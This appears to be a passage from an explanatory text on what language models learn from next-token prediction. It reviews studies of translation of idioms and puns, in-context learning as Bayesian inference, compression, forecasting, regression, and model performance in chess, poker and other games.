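Plenty of training text doesn't guarantee a good translation either. In *Be My Cheese?*, Van Doren, Ford and colleagues (2026) had seven models translate five English marketing emails into 15 languages, from Mexican Spanish and Japanese to Swahili and Urdu. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Mistral Medium 3.1, DeepSeek V3.1, gpt-oss 120B, Llama 4 and Aya Expanse 8B. Five native speakers of each language rated the full emails and 25 selected passages on a 0–3 scale.

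| Type of passage | Passages | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday references | 4 | 2.20 |
| Cultural concepts, such as "koozies" or "zero-waste" | 13 | 2.19 |
| Idioms | 4 | 1.65 |
| Puns | 4 | 1.45 |

The averages exclude passages that a model left in English. This happened most often with idioms, so the 1.65 overstates how well the models handled them. For whole emails, GPT-5 had the highest average, 2.10, and Aya Expanse the lowest, 1.09. The differences among GPT-5, Claude and Mistral were not statistically significant.

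The 13,125 passage ratings cover only four idioms and four puns. Ratings varied much more between passages than between raters, so a different set of puns could have given a noticeably different average. The study also had no human translations for comparison. A pun depends on two meanings that happen to share a sound in English, and the target language often has no equivalent. A professional translator might write a new joke or drop the pun, and we don't know how the raters would have scored either choice. The prompt asked for a translation for use in a particular country, but didn't tell the model that it could depart from the original.

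All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but idioms were still a problem in 2026. Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere found through human evaluation that early versions of North Small Translate struggled with idioms, tone and formality. They then built training data from 50,000 English sentences that contained idioms or literal paraphrases of them. Where they had a paraphrase, they translated that instead of the idiom. Otherwise, they had several models translate the idiom and kept the version that a judge model rated highest. After filtering, they had 512,000 translated sentences.

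Models also make mistakes on ordinary text. Tencent examined 5,000 translations of real-world material by its earlier model, Hy-MT2, and found at least one accuracy problem in 56% of them and an omission or addition in 21%. According to *Hy-MT3*, the new version has 43% fewer translations with a mistranslation and 74% fewer with an omission or addition. Specialised tests at WMT25 also showed weaknesses with technical terms, nonstandard spelling and grammatical gender in certain language pairs.

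### Missing data, unused instructions or weak generation?

A model may translate badly because its training data included too little of the language, because it failed to use what it learned or the instructions it was given, or because it can understand the source but can't write the target language. These causes need different remedies.

The best test of the first explanation, missing data, would be to add data and change nothing else. Tencent's Hy-MT2, which covered 38 languages, and Hy-MT3, which covers 102, come fairly close to that test. From one to the other, the 30-billion-weight version's score rose from 67.8 to 92.7 in the 64 lower-resource languages paired with English, but only from 92.1 to 94.8 in the 33 other languages. Tencent also improved other parts of the training, but those improvements should have helped both groups. The 33 languages had less room to improve, so the comparison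 somewhat exaggerates the difference. Still, most of the gain in the 64 languages probably came from training on them. Missing data was therefore a large part of the problem, and the model was able to learn these languages.

The clearest failure to follow instructions comes from the Serbian test at WMT25, which required Cyrillic. The UvA-MT system wrote 95.7% of its words in Latin letters but still scored 76.2, so it evidently could translate into Serbian but used the wrong alphabet. Models that write formal Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect may be failing in a similar way. When a model writes Swahili instead of Maasai, the cause is less clear, because a model that can't write Maasai can't follow the instruction. Adding a few example translations to the prompt might help distinguish a failure to follow instructions from an inability to write the language. With PaLM, such examples were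 enough to correct almost all the answers in the wrong language.

Reasoning lets a model use more of its knowledge without changing its weights. In the 64 languages paired with English, it raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, which has 35 billion weights, from 82.2 to 88.7. The other judge, GPT-OSS, also scored Qwen higher with reasoning, at 84.5 compared with 80.9. So Qwen left some of its knowledge unused when it answered directly. The much smaller Gemma 4 E4B gained only 1.4 points, from 68.4 to 69.8. Perhaps it had little more knowledge to use, though small models may also reason less well.

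Weak generation is harder to isolate because it may itself be due to missing data, since writing a language takes more knowledge of it than reading does. This could be true even of Llama's results with Xhosa, which look like a clear case of weak generation. To test this, a researcher could compare the probabilities the model assigns to pairs of Xhosa sentences, one correct and one with a wrong ending. If the correct sentence usually received the higher probability but the model made the same mistakes in its own writing, the fault would lie in generation. If neither sentence was consistently more probable, the model would need more Xhosa training data.

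A simple shortage of text probably doesn't explain why models translate idioms poorly. In the study by Van Doren and colleagues, translations of the selected passages into Mexican Spanish got significantly lower ratings than those into Taiwanese Mandarin, although models train on a great deal of Spanish. Different people rated the two languages, so stricter raters may account for some of the gap. The researchers suspect that models lack text that shows how people in a particular place talk, but they didn't vary the training data to test this. Researchers could ask a model what an idiom means before asking it to translate the sentence. If it explains the idiom correctly but then translates it word for word, it has the knowledge and isn't using it.

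## What other skills does text prediction produce, and why?

People carry out many tasks in writing besides translation. Web pages contain questions followed by answers, articles followed by summaries, and sums followed by results. Doing these tasks lowers a model's loss on such text, just as translating does when a translation follows its original.

If a page contains "17 × 24 = 408", a model can predict "408" by multiplying or by recalling this equation from memory. Training rewards the right answer either way, so finding out whether the model learned to multiply requires other evidence.

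Radford and colleagues expressed the general idea as a probability. A system built for one task estimates $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input})$. A general system has to estimate

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{input}, \text{task})$$

because the same article could call for a summary, a translation or an answer to a question. As with translation, all three parts fit into one string of text. A reading exercise becomes the words "answer the question", then a document, a question and its answer. When Radford and colleagues wrote their paper, the most ambitious attempts to train one network on many tasks had combined 10 and 17 sets of examples. They speculated that web text would supply far more tasks without anyone having to collect them.

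GPT-2's results gave this some support. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, it scored 55 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers, matching or beating three of four systems trained on more than 127,000 examples of the task. GPT-2 also set records at guessing missing words in stories, but that task is so close to its training that the result is weaker evidence of transfer.

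### Prompting as a guess about the task

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) suggests that a model uses the examples in a few-shot prompt to work out which task it faces. In this theory, a hidden concept shapes each training document, such as the usual order of name, nationality and occupation in a short biography. To predict the rest of a document, the model must infer the concept from the beginning, and it applies the same skill to a prompt.

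If $\theta$ stands for a possible task and $y$ for an answer, then

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\theta} p(y \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\, p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})$$

$$p(\theta \mid \text{prompt}) \propto p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)$$

The model's prediction is an average over tasks, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt. Xie and colleagues write this average as an integral instead of a sum, to allow for a continuous range of concepts.

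Suppose a prompt ends in "Marie Curie was", and the task can only be to give a nationality or an occupation. The model initially assigns a probability of 0.8 to the occupation task and 0.2 to the nationality task. Under the nationality task, "Polish" has a probability of 0.5 and "physicist" 0.01. Under the occupation task, "Polish" has a probability of 0.01 and "physicist" 0.6. The user then adds the example "Albert Einstein was German". "German" has a probability of 0.6 under the nationality task and 0.02 under the occupation task, so the weights become proportional to 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for nationality and 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 for occupation. The nationality task now has a probability of 0.12/0.136, or about 0.88. A second example, "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", with the same two probabilities for "Indian", makes the nationality task almost certain.

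| Examples in the prompt | Probability of the nationality task | "Polish" | "physicist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The model had already learned that Curie was Polish, and the examples only indicated which fact to give. Each example multiplied the odds in favour of nationality by 0.6/0.02 = 30, so the weight of a wrong task falls exponentially with the number of examples.

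A real prompt is an odd document, however. In a biography, "German" is hardly ever followed by "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that with enough examples the model still makes the best possible prediction, provided that for every wrong task $\theta$

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the right task and $k$ is the number of tokens in an example. $\mathrm{KL}_j$ measures how differently the two tasks predict the $j$-th token, and the right-hand side allows for the unnatural breaks between examples. Longer examples add terms on the left, so both the wording of the questions and the answers help identify the task.

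The researchers tested this on an artificial language with five concepts and about 10 million tokens of training text. Small models did become more accurate with more examples and longer ones. They failed to learn from the prompt when all the training documents had the same concept or when the prompt used a concept absent from training. Rearranging four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, and GPT-3 had been similarly sensitive to order.

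Real text breaks several of the theory's assumptions. Each artificial document has one concept and comes from a simple random process, whereas a web page can move from a recipe to an advertisement to an argument in the comments. The theory also assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text perfectly, and that the task in the prompt was among the concepts in that text, but users often ask for something new. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) reports that later researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions, and that one group found transformers can handle kinds of function absent from their training.

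There is also evidence against the theory as a literal description. If the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian learner's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing one more example. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites work showing that language models violate this condition, so the formula is probably only an approximation. It does fit some translation results. A few examples were enough to stop PaLM from answering in the wrong language, as if it could already translate and only needed to identify the task.

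### Compressing images and speech

Tasks that look nothing like prose, such as compressing data, are a harder test of what text prediction teaches. Any program that predicts data can also compress it. Arithmetic coding stores a symbol to which the predictor gave probability $p$ in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 8 bits for a probability of 1/256. The size of the compressed file is therefore the training loss, measured in bits.

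In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues used this to test Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model trained on web pages, books and code. They gave it a gigabyte of greyscale image patches and a gigabyte of recorded English speech, both cut into pieces of 2,048 bytes. Chinchilla processed each piece separately, with its weights fixed. The table shows the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

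| Compressor | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 53.4 | 23.1 |
| Format designed for the purpose (PNG, FLAC) | 58.5 | 30.3 |
| Transformer with 3.2 million weights, trained on Wikipedia | 215.8 | 228.2 |

The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% and 16.4%, but the model beat the specialised formats by either set of figures. It would be useless as a practical compressor, because anyone unpacking the file would also need the model's 140 gigabytes of weights.

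Chinchilla's training text may have included a few encoded images or recordings, though the researchers think this is unlikely. Hidden examples are therefore a much weaker explanation here than for translation. The model probably transferred an ability to pick up regularities within a short sequence, such as neighbouring pixels having similar brightness, and compressing a picture well doesn't require recognising what it shows.

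The small transformer more than doubled the size of the files, so training on text does not always produce the ability to compress other kinds of data. It was trained on only 100 megabytes of Wikipedia, and more text might have helped. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* by training small transformers on 165 gigabytes of text, images or audio. Models trained on audio compressed new audio to 49% of its size, counting the model's own weights, compared with 54% for FLAC. But models trained only on text couldn't beat standard compressors on images or audio. Transfer to new kinds of data therefore seems to need a large model, although large models also train on more varied text.

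### Forecasting a series of numbers

A language model can forecast electricity demand or passenger numbers if someone writes the past values as text and has the model continue the sequence. In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-3 and Llama 2. For GPT-3, they put spaces between the digits so that each became its own token, and dropped the decimal points. The series 0.12, 1.23, 12.30 became "1 2 , 1 2 3 , 1 2 3 0". They sampled 20 continuations and used the median at each step as the forecast.

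Across three collections totalling 29 datasets, this method had the lowest or second-lowest average error, even though its competitors had trained on the series being forecast. Gruver and colleagues attribute this result to language models' tendencies to favour simple patterns and to repeat themselves. Repetition is the right way to continue a sequence such as 4.2, 8.6, 1.0, 4.2, 8.6. Many real series repeat daily or yearly, so a model can forecast them fairly well without information about what the numbers represent.

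More capable models did not always forecast better. GPT-4 forecast worse than GPT-3, and the chat versions of Llama 2 did worse than the base versions. The researchers attribute this to the way GPT-4 splits numbers into tokens and to post-training, which can make a model's probabilities less reliable.

Other researchers had built forecasters around a pretrained language model and trained them further on numerical data. Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, took three such systems and either removed the language model or replaced it with a small untrained component. Across 13 datasets with two error measures each, at least one altered version beat the original in 26, 22 and 19 of the 26 cases for the three systems. Each original had three altered versions, so if all four had been equally good, an altered one would have won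 about 19 or 20 times by chance. The results are good evidence that the language model didn't help, but they suggest it did harm only in some systems. The experiment also doesn't test Gruver and colleagues' method, which involves no further training. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls the evidence mixed on whether language models help with forecasting.

*GIFT-Eval-CTX* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests current models more directly. It compares forecasts by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, which were given the history of 10,000 series, with those of systems pretrained on numerical series. The table shows errors relative to a simple rule that repeats the last season, so lower is better and 1 means no improvement.

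| Forecaster | Past values only | With hints about the future |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3, a dedicated forecaster | 0.780 | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.953 | 0.565 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.109 | 0.781 |

Both language models did worse than all four dedicated forecasters in the test when given only past values, and Claude also did worse than the simple rule. The researchers had chosen stretches of data that were difficult for dedicated forecasters, which should have favoured the language models. GPT-3 had earlier done well against older methods, many of which were trained on one small dataset at a time. Dedicated forecasters have since been pretrained at large scale too.

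The hints described what actually happened next, including the trend, the range of values and the timing of sudden changes. The second column therefore measures how well a model turns a description into numbers, a task that favors language models. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) tests forecasts that depend on outside factors and gives those factors to every system. On a scale where copying the last value scores 0%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.5% and TimesFM-3 scored 61.6%, but Claude took about 270 seconds per series and TimesFM-3 took less than half a second.

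### Learning a function from examples

Regression means predicting a number from other numbers. In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) prompted language models with 50 sets of inputs and their outputs, then asked for the output of a 51st set. They generated the data from formulas, so the particular numbers were almost certainly new to the models. In one task, where only one of three inputs affected the output, the average error over 100 runs was 0.14 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.12 for linear regression, 2.26 for GPT-4 and 5.32 for random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees.

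The comparison with random forest flatters the language model, since that method is poorly suited to straight lines and had only 50 points to learn from. Another result is more impressive. The researchers made up a wavy function,

$$y = x + 10\sin\left(\frac{5\pi x}{100}\right) + 10\cos\left(\frac{6\pi x}{100}\right)$$

and eight of the ten best methods on it were language models. The models had much more trouble when the outputs came from a neural network with random weights, which follows no simple formula.

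Language models have done less well on real data. In *Large Language Models as Universal Predictors?*, Pavlidis, Perifanis and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on small tables of measurements. They scored the predictions with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. When predicting the progress of diabetes in 442 patients, linear regression scored 0.45, GPT-5 with reasoning scored −0.24, and OpenAI's o3 scored −1.41. When predicting a motor's response from only four inputs, GPT-5 scored 0.89 with reasoning and −0.21 without it, while the best conventional methods scored above 0.95.

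The number of inputs may explain part of this. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) studied the related task of sorting the rows of a table into classes. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the whole table in one prompt, without tools, and varied the number of columns while keeping the information in them roughly the same. Claude's accuracy fell as columns were added, and with 16 or more it usually did no better than always guessing the most common class. The eight conventional methods used for comparison stayed level or improved. Claude could still find and copy an answer hidden among 60 columns, so it could read the table but not combine the columns.

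By contrast, *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models' errors came close to those of Gaussian-process regression, a strong conventional method. Its functions had at most four inputs, so the two results don't conflict. On data with two columns, Claude's classifications matched those of methods that give a point the same class as its neighbours up to 91.6% of the time. A model seems able to learn a new function from a prompt when comparing a case with similar ones is enough, but not when it has to add up many weak clues.

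Garnelo and Czarnecki also found that Claude had memorised some popular test datasets. They removed every row of one class from the prompt, so the examples no longer showed that the class existed. Claude still assigned the missing label almost perfectly in two well-known datasets, on iris flowers and breast cancer. The same contamination raises translation scores, and it's a reason to trust results on the generated functions more than results on well-known datasets.

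### How far skill follows the training text

A model that had learned a fully general method of adding would add rare numbers as accurately as common ones. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) compared the arithmetic accuracy of several open models with how often the numbers occurred in their training text. The models were more accurate with frequent numbers, and in some cases the gap between the most and least frequent tenth exceeded 70 percentage points. Common numbers also tend to be small or round, which could make the arithmetic easier, so frequency may not account for all of the difference.

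In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of familiar tasks. For example, they asked models to add in base 9, where 35 + 26 is 62. A person who understands carrying can adapt after a little practice, but the models did much worse than in base 10. They also did much worse on other altered tasks, including questions about altered chess positions. The models still got a fair number of altered problems right, so they had learned more than a list of answers.

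The answer itself matters too. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted along the alphabet. It got 51% right when the message was a likely sequence of words, and 13% when it was an unlikely one. The method of decoding is identical in both cases. Bayes' rule, which explained why models read Xhosa better than they write it, suggests a reason:

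$$P(\text{message} \mid \text{code}) \propto P(\text{message})\, P(\text{code} \mid \text{message})$$

A perfect decoder gives the last factor a value of 1 for the true message and 0 for every other, so the first factor makes no difference. When the model is unsure how to decode the text, it favors the more plausible message, which helps with ordinary sentences and hurts with strange ones.

Training models to reason has weakened some of these effects. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), by the same research group, tested OpenAI's o1 and found that it improved most on unusual versions of common tasks. But in all four tasks examined, including ciphers and reversing a list of words, o1 still scored higher when the correct output was a likely one. The penalty for unfamiliar tasks therefore shrank more clearly than the advantage for likely answers. The test is two years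 old, and its figures shouldn't be applied to current models, which reason for longer and can often run a program to do the decoding.

Models appear to do more than look up stored answers. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated which training documents most influenced a model's answers. They used influence functions, which approximate how the probability of an answer would change if a document carried more or less weight in training. The most influential documents often contained the answers to factual questions, but usually not the answers to simple mathematical problems. For those problems, the documents tended to show a method of solution, such as a formula or code, and the same documents influenced the answers to several problems of the same type.

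The researchers could search only a sample of the training text, so the answers may have been in documents they didn't search. Even so, the contrast between facts and reasoning would be hard to explain if the model handled both by recall. The contrast also fits the frequency effects, since a model can learn a procedure from worked examples and still apply it less reliably to numbers, rules or answers that rarely appeared with it.

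### What these skills have in common with translation

In translation, forecasting and regression, the prompt contains most of what the model needs. The model can refer to the French sentence while it writes the English one, and to the past values while it continues a series. It must supply a way of relating one part of a sequence to another. Ordinary text gives it constant practice at this, because names recur, lists keep their format and writers refer back to earlier points.

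An approximate answer is also useful in each of these tasks. A translation can survive one poor word, a forecast can be slightly off, and a compressor saves space with every small improvement in its probabilities. In arithmetic and ciphers, however, a single wrong digit or letter spoils the result, and the effects of rare numbers and unlikely answers show most clearly there.

Web text contains millions of translations and a great many sentences in each language, but little that resembles the data in numerical tasks, such as a gigabyte of pixels. Compression is therefore better evidence than translation that a skill can arise without examples of the task. The lack of examples may also be why language models have done less well against specialists on numerical tasks than on translation.

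## How well do general language models play chess and other strategic games?

The web contains millions of complete chess games in a simple written notation, so a lack of examples can't explain why a language model plays chess badly. Predicting the next token of such a record means predicting a player's next move. In September 2023, users discovered that OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct had learned a great deal from such records. When they gave it the record of an unfinished game, it continued about as well as a decent club player, with a rating of around 1750 Elo. OpenAI's chat models of the same period often made an illegal move before the game was over.

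### Elo ratings

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the expected score, which is the share of the points a player should win if a win counts as one point and a draw as half. Against an opponent rated $d$ points higher, the expected score is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

If a player rated 1500 meets one rated 1700, $d$ is 200 and $E$ is $1/(1 + 10^{0.5})$, or about 0.24. Over 100 games, the weaker player should score about 24 points. With a rating gap of 400, the weaker player should score only about 9.

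The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change its predictions. A rating is therefore meaningful only within a pool of players who have faced one another or the same opponents. Chess.com, the difficulty levels of a chess program and a league of language models can each have a different scale. For example, a program that picks legal moves at random is rated −122 in one of the studies below and 1524 in another.

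### What the surprise of 2023 showed

GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct was a completion model, which continues a text instead of holding a conversation. To make it play, a user wrote the beginning of a game record:

```
[White "Player A"]
[Black "Player B"]

1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3.
```

A likely continuation is "Bb5", the bishop move that begins the Spanish opening. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, described the model's play in a blog post, and the computer scientist Mathieu Acher later tested it against the chess engine Stockfish. Acher estimated its Elo rating at about 1750, though 16% of the games included an illegal move. The model also handled strange openings, so it wasn't just repeating famous games.

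Chat models did far worse in an early test by the independent researcher Maxim Saplin. They played Black against a program that moved at random, and they could request a list of legal moves. None of them won a game, and a chat version of GPT-3.5 failed to make any moves. A random mover in their place would have won occasionally, since White won 10.5% of games between two random movers.

The difference could come from the prompts as well as from chat training. Saplin's models saw a diagram of the board without the earlier moves, and had to reply with exact commands such as "make_move e7e5". Web text contains many game records but few conversations like this. The chess blogger Dynomight found in 2024 that the chat model GPT-4o played much better when it first had to write out the whole game so far. Its earlier prompts had evidently hidden part of its ability, much as English language labels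 hid PaLM's ability to translate.

Chess games in the training data are the obvious source of the ability. OpenAI's paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) mentions that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in this notation, and only games by players rated 1800 or higher. The rating threshold implies that GPT-4's developers deliberately selected chess games for it, even though pretraining had no chess objective. The paper doesn't say whether the same is true of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. If that model trained on a similar collection, its play is evidence that next-token prediction can teach chess from many good examples, but much weaker evidence that chess skill arises from general text.

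### LLM CHESS

Saplin's test grew into a larger study, *LLM Chess*. In it, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) argue that the favourable results of 2023 often came from a few models and idealised prompts. They wanted to see how models play as agents that request information and then act, which is closer to how people now use them.

On each turn, a model could view the board, get a list of legal moves, or make a move. It had up to ten turns to make each move, with three attempts at each turn, and lost the game if it ran out. It received no record of earlier moves. Forty-four models each played 30 games as Black against an opponent that moved at random. More than ten others lost every game because they couldn't follow the procedure. The table shows the average outcome for the 44.

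| Outcome | 15 reasoning models | 29 other models |
|---|---|---|
| Won by checkmate | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Drew | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Lost by failing to follow instructions | 24.4% | 71.9% |
| Lost by checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |

The models without reasoning mostly lost because they failed to follow the procedure for playing, and when they did follow it, they usually still didn't win. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max completed all its games and drew 29 of 30, apparently mostly because the games reached the 100-move limit. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, won all 30 games at medium effort.

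Reasoning also improved the moves themselves. Kolasani and colleagues counted a move as a blunder if it reduced the player's estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. GPT-4.1-mini, which doesn't reason before answering, blundered on 31.3% of its moves, compared with 4.2% for o4-mini at medium reasoning effort.

The researchers then had the better models play Dragon 1, a chess engine whose makers had matched its difficulty levels to chess.com ratings. The lowest level corresponds to 250 Elo, and each further level adds 125. At low effort, o3 was rated 758. It was the only rated model above the chess.com average of 611, but it was far below the world's best player, Magnus Carlsen, who is rated 2839 on the site.

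The rating of 758 may be too low for o3. At that rating, its expected score against the level rated 750 is about 46%, after adjusting for always playing Black, but it scored 71.9%. It must have done worse than expected against weaker levels, perhaps because the researchers counted timeouts as losses in these games. Its score of only 3% against the level rated 1375 fits the rating well. The researchers didn't rate o3 at medium effort, the setting at which it had beaten the random mover every time.

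Small changes to the procedure had large effects. When the prompt included the board and the legal moves, so that the model only had to choose a move, o4-mini's score against the random mover rose from 73.3% to 96.7%. Separately, replacing the board diagram with a standard one-line code for the position raised it to 95.0%. xAI's Grok 3 Mini improved by 10 points with the simpler procedure and hardly at all with the new notation. With 30 games per setting, a 10-point change could be luck, but o4-mini's gains are too large for that. LLM CHESS therefore measures both chess skill and the ability to operate an unfamiliar interface, and some models are much weaker at the second.

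### ChessArena

Liu, He and colleagues (2025) used a simpler procedure in *ChessArena*, where thirteen models played over 800 games, mostly against one another. Each received the position and the last ten moves, and most also received a list of the legal moves. The ratings use Glicko, a refinement of Elo that tracks how uncertain each rating is, and every player starts at 1500.

The researchers added two other players, a random mover and Maia-1100, a program that imitates human amateurs. Maia-1100 learned to predict the moves of people rated around 1100 on the chess site Lichess, where the program itself is rated about 1600. The reasoning models used reasoning in these games, and GPT-4.1 and the Qwen models could write down their thoughts before moving. The table shows some of the ratings.

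| Player | List of legal moves | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-1100 | no | 2220 |
| o3 | no | 1948 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 1819 |
| Qwen3-8B after chess training | yes | 1776 |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | 1686 |
| Random mover | yes | 1524 |
| Qwen3-235B | yes | 1483 |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 1335 |

No language model beat Maia-1100. The strongest, o3, was rated 272 points lower, so it should score about 17% against Maia. Both ratings are uncertain by about 160 points either way, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. GPT-4.1's lead over the random mover corresponds to an expected score of 72%, much better than models without reasoning usually managed in LLM CHESS. The simpler procedure probably accounts for a good part of the difference.

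The players differed more on chess puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move in a sequence was right. Maia solved 74.6% of about 1,000 puzzles and o3 solved 55.6%, while no other language model solved more than 15%. The puzzles came from Lichess's public database, so some models may have been trained on them.

Liu and colleagues also tried to improve Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights and one of the weakest in the test. Fine-tuning it on conversations about chess and then on selected games from ChessArena raised its rating from 1335 to 1612. Reinforcement learning, with Stockfish scoring the moves, raised it to 1776. The model went from worse than random to above GPT-4.1, which suggests that much of its original weakness came from a lack of relevant practice.

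The improvement depended heavily on the list of legal moves. Training raised the share of positions in which the model chose one of Stockfish's top three moves from 13.4% to 40.2% with the list, and from 2.1% to 20.2% without it. Moves picked at random scored 14.8%. Training also taught the model most of the rules. Without the list, 87.6% of its moves were legal, up from 9.8%. But if illegal moves count as lost games, the trained model's moves without the list were on average no better than random ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may still depend on memorisation.

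They also report better scores on tests of programming, mathematics and logic after the chess training, and suggest that strategic reasoning transfers to other subjects. But the training games came from an arena full of stronger models, and from their written reasoning Qwen could instead have learned useful habits that have little to do with chess.

### Kaggle Game Arena

In August 2025, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, opened a public league for general models. According to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, every model plays every other model many times, and the results of all the games determine the ranking.

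The league opened with a three-day knockout tournament for eight models. Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess* reports that o3 won all three of its matches 4–0, including the final against Grok 4. It also reports that each pair of models played at least 40 games for the full ranking, without tools and without a program to check that their moves were legal.

By February 2026 the leaders had changed. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the two highest chess ratings, well ahead of the Gemini 2.5 models. Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, adds that ideas such as pawn structure and king safety appear in the models' reasoning. This is weak evidence about how the models choose moves, because these terms are common in chess books and a model can use them to justify a bad move.

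On an unrelated ranking, the AI Chess Leaderboard, the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro placed first among 265 models that spring, with a rating of 1869 when models reasoned (Doroshenko, 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest*). Gemini 3 Pro led the leaderboard's separate list for "continuation", which presumably means continuing a game record as in 2023, with a rating of 1810.

### Comparison with people and chess engines

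The ratings of o3 show that a rating means little by itself. Both columns are for o3, though LLM CHESS limited it to low effort.

| Player | LLM CHESS | ChessArena |
|---|---|---|
| Random mover | −122 | 1524 |
| o3 | 758 | 1948 |
| Human yardstick | 611 (average chess.com player) | 2220 (Maia-1100) |

In one study o3 beats an average chess.com player, and in another it loses to Maia, which imitates amateurs. The chess.com average covers 63 million players, many of them beginners, whereas Maia plays like a reasonably experienced amateur. The two results are consistent if o3's strength falls between those levels.

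Epoch AI, a research organisation, compares models and people on the same tasks, which avoids the problem of separate rating pools. Its *Chess Puzzles* (2025) has 100 new positions, each with a single best move according to Stockfish. A program generated the positions, so no model can have seen them before. When the test came out in December 2025, the best model found fewer than 40% of the moves.

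Five people each tried 20 of the positions. The best two, rated 2400 and 2035 by the US Chess Federation, solved 75%, and the others solved between 40% and 50%. With only 20 positions, one lucky guess raises a score by 5 percentage points. The sample was also somewhat harder than the full set, as the models later scored an average of 5.4 points lower on it. This makes it fairly likely that all five players were better at the task than the best model of late 2025, but they were all much stronger than the average chess.com player.

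Chess engines are much stronger than language models. CCRL (2026), a group that tests engines by having them play each other, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in May 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating of 1869 comes from a different pool, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. If they were, Gemini could expect to score about one point in 64,000 games. Even if the true gap were 500 points smaller, it could expect about one point in 3,600. Google itself says that specialised engines would beat every frontier model.

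Some language models that play chess well contain a chess engine. In October 2026, Princeton researchers released Queen, a language model that plays at 2697 Elo and explains its moves. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that its rating drops to 514 without the built-in engine network.

### Poker and Go

Poker players can't see one another's cards, so they must estimate probabilities and guess what opponents hold. Nine chatbots played a five-day tournament in 2025, and o3 won. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* attributes the win to consistent play and reports that most of the models played well but struggled with bluffing, table position, and basic mathematics. Game Arena added two-player Texas hold'em in February 2026. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* has 17 models play 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables.

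Luck makes poker results harder to interpret than chess results. Suppose a good player wins an average of 5 big blinds (the larger of the compulsory bets) per 100 hands, with a standard deviation of 90 per 100 hands, which is realistic for this form of poker. The standard error of the player's average is $90/\sqrt{10}$, or about 28, after 1,000 hands, and $90/\sqrt{200}$, or about 6.4, after 20,000 hands. Both are larger than the player's advantage. A short tournament can therefore expose serious mistakes, but it can't reliably show which of several similar models is best.

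The models in these competitions also play only against each other, so a winner could still be a poor player by human standards. Specialised programs have been able to beat top professionals at two-player hold'em since 2017.

There is hardly any evidence about how well general models play Go. Google named Go and poker among the next games for the arena, but in February 2026 it added poker and Werewolf, a party game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy. The Gemini 3 models led in Werewolf too. Werewolf is played entirely through discussion, so it is much closer to ordinary text than Go is.

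### The newest models and unfamiliar games

As of early December 2026, the models released since September, such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, seem to have no ratings from full games of chess, Go or poker. The ratings above therefore describe models at least half a year old. The newer models may well play better, since Gemini improved considerably from one generation to the next.

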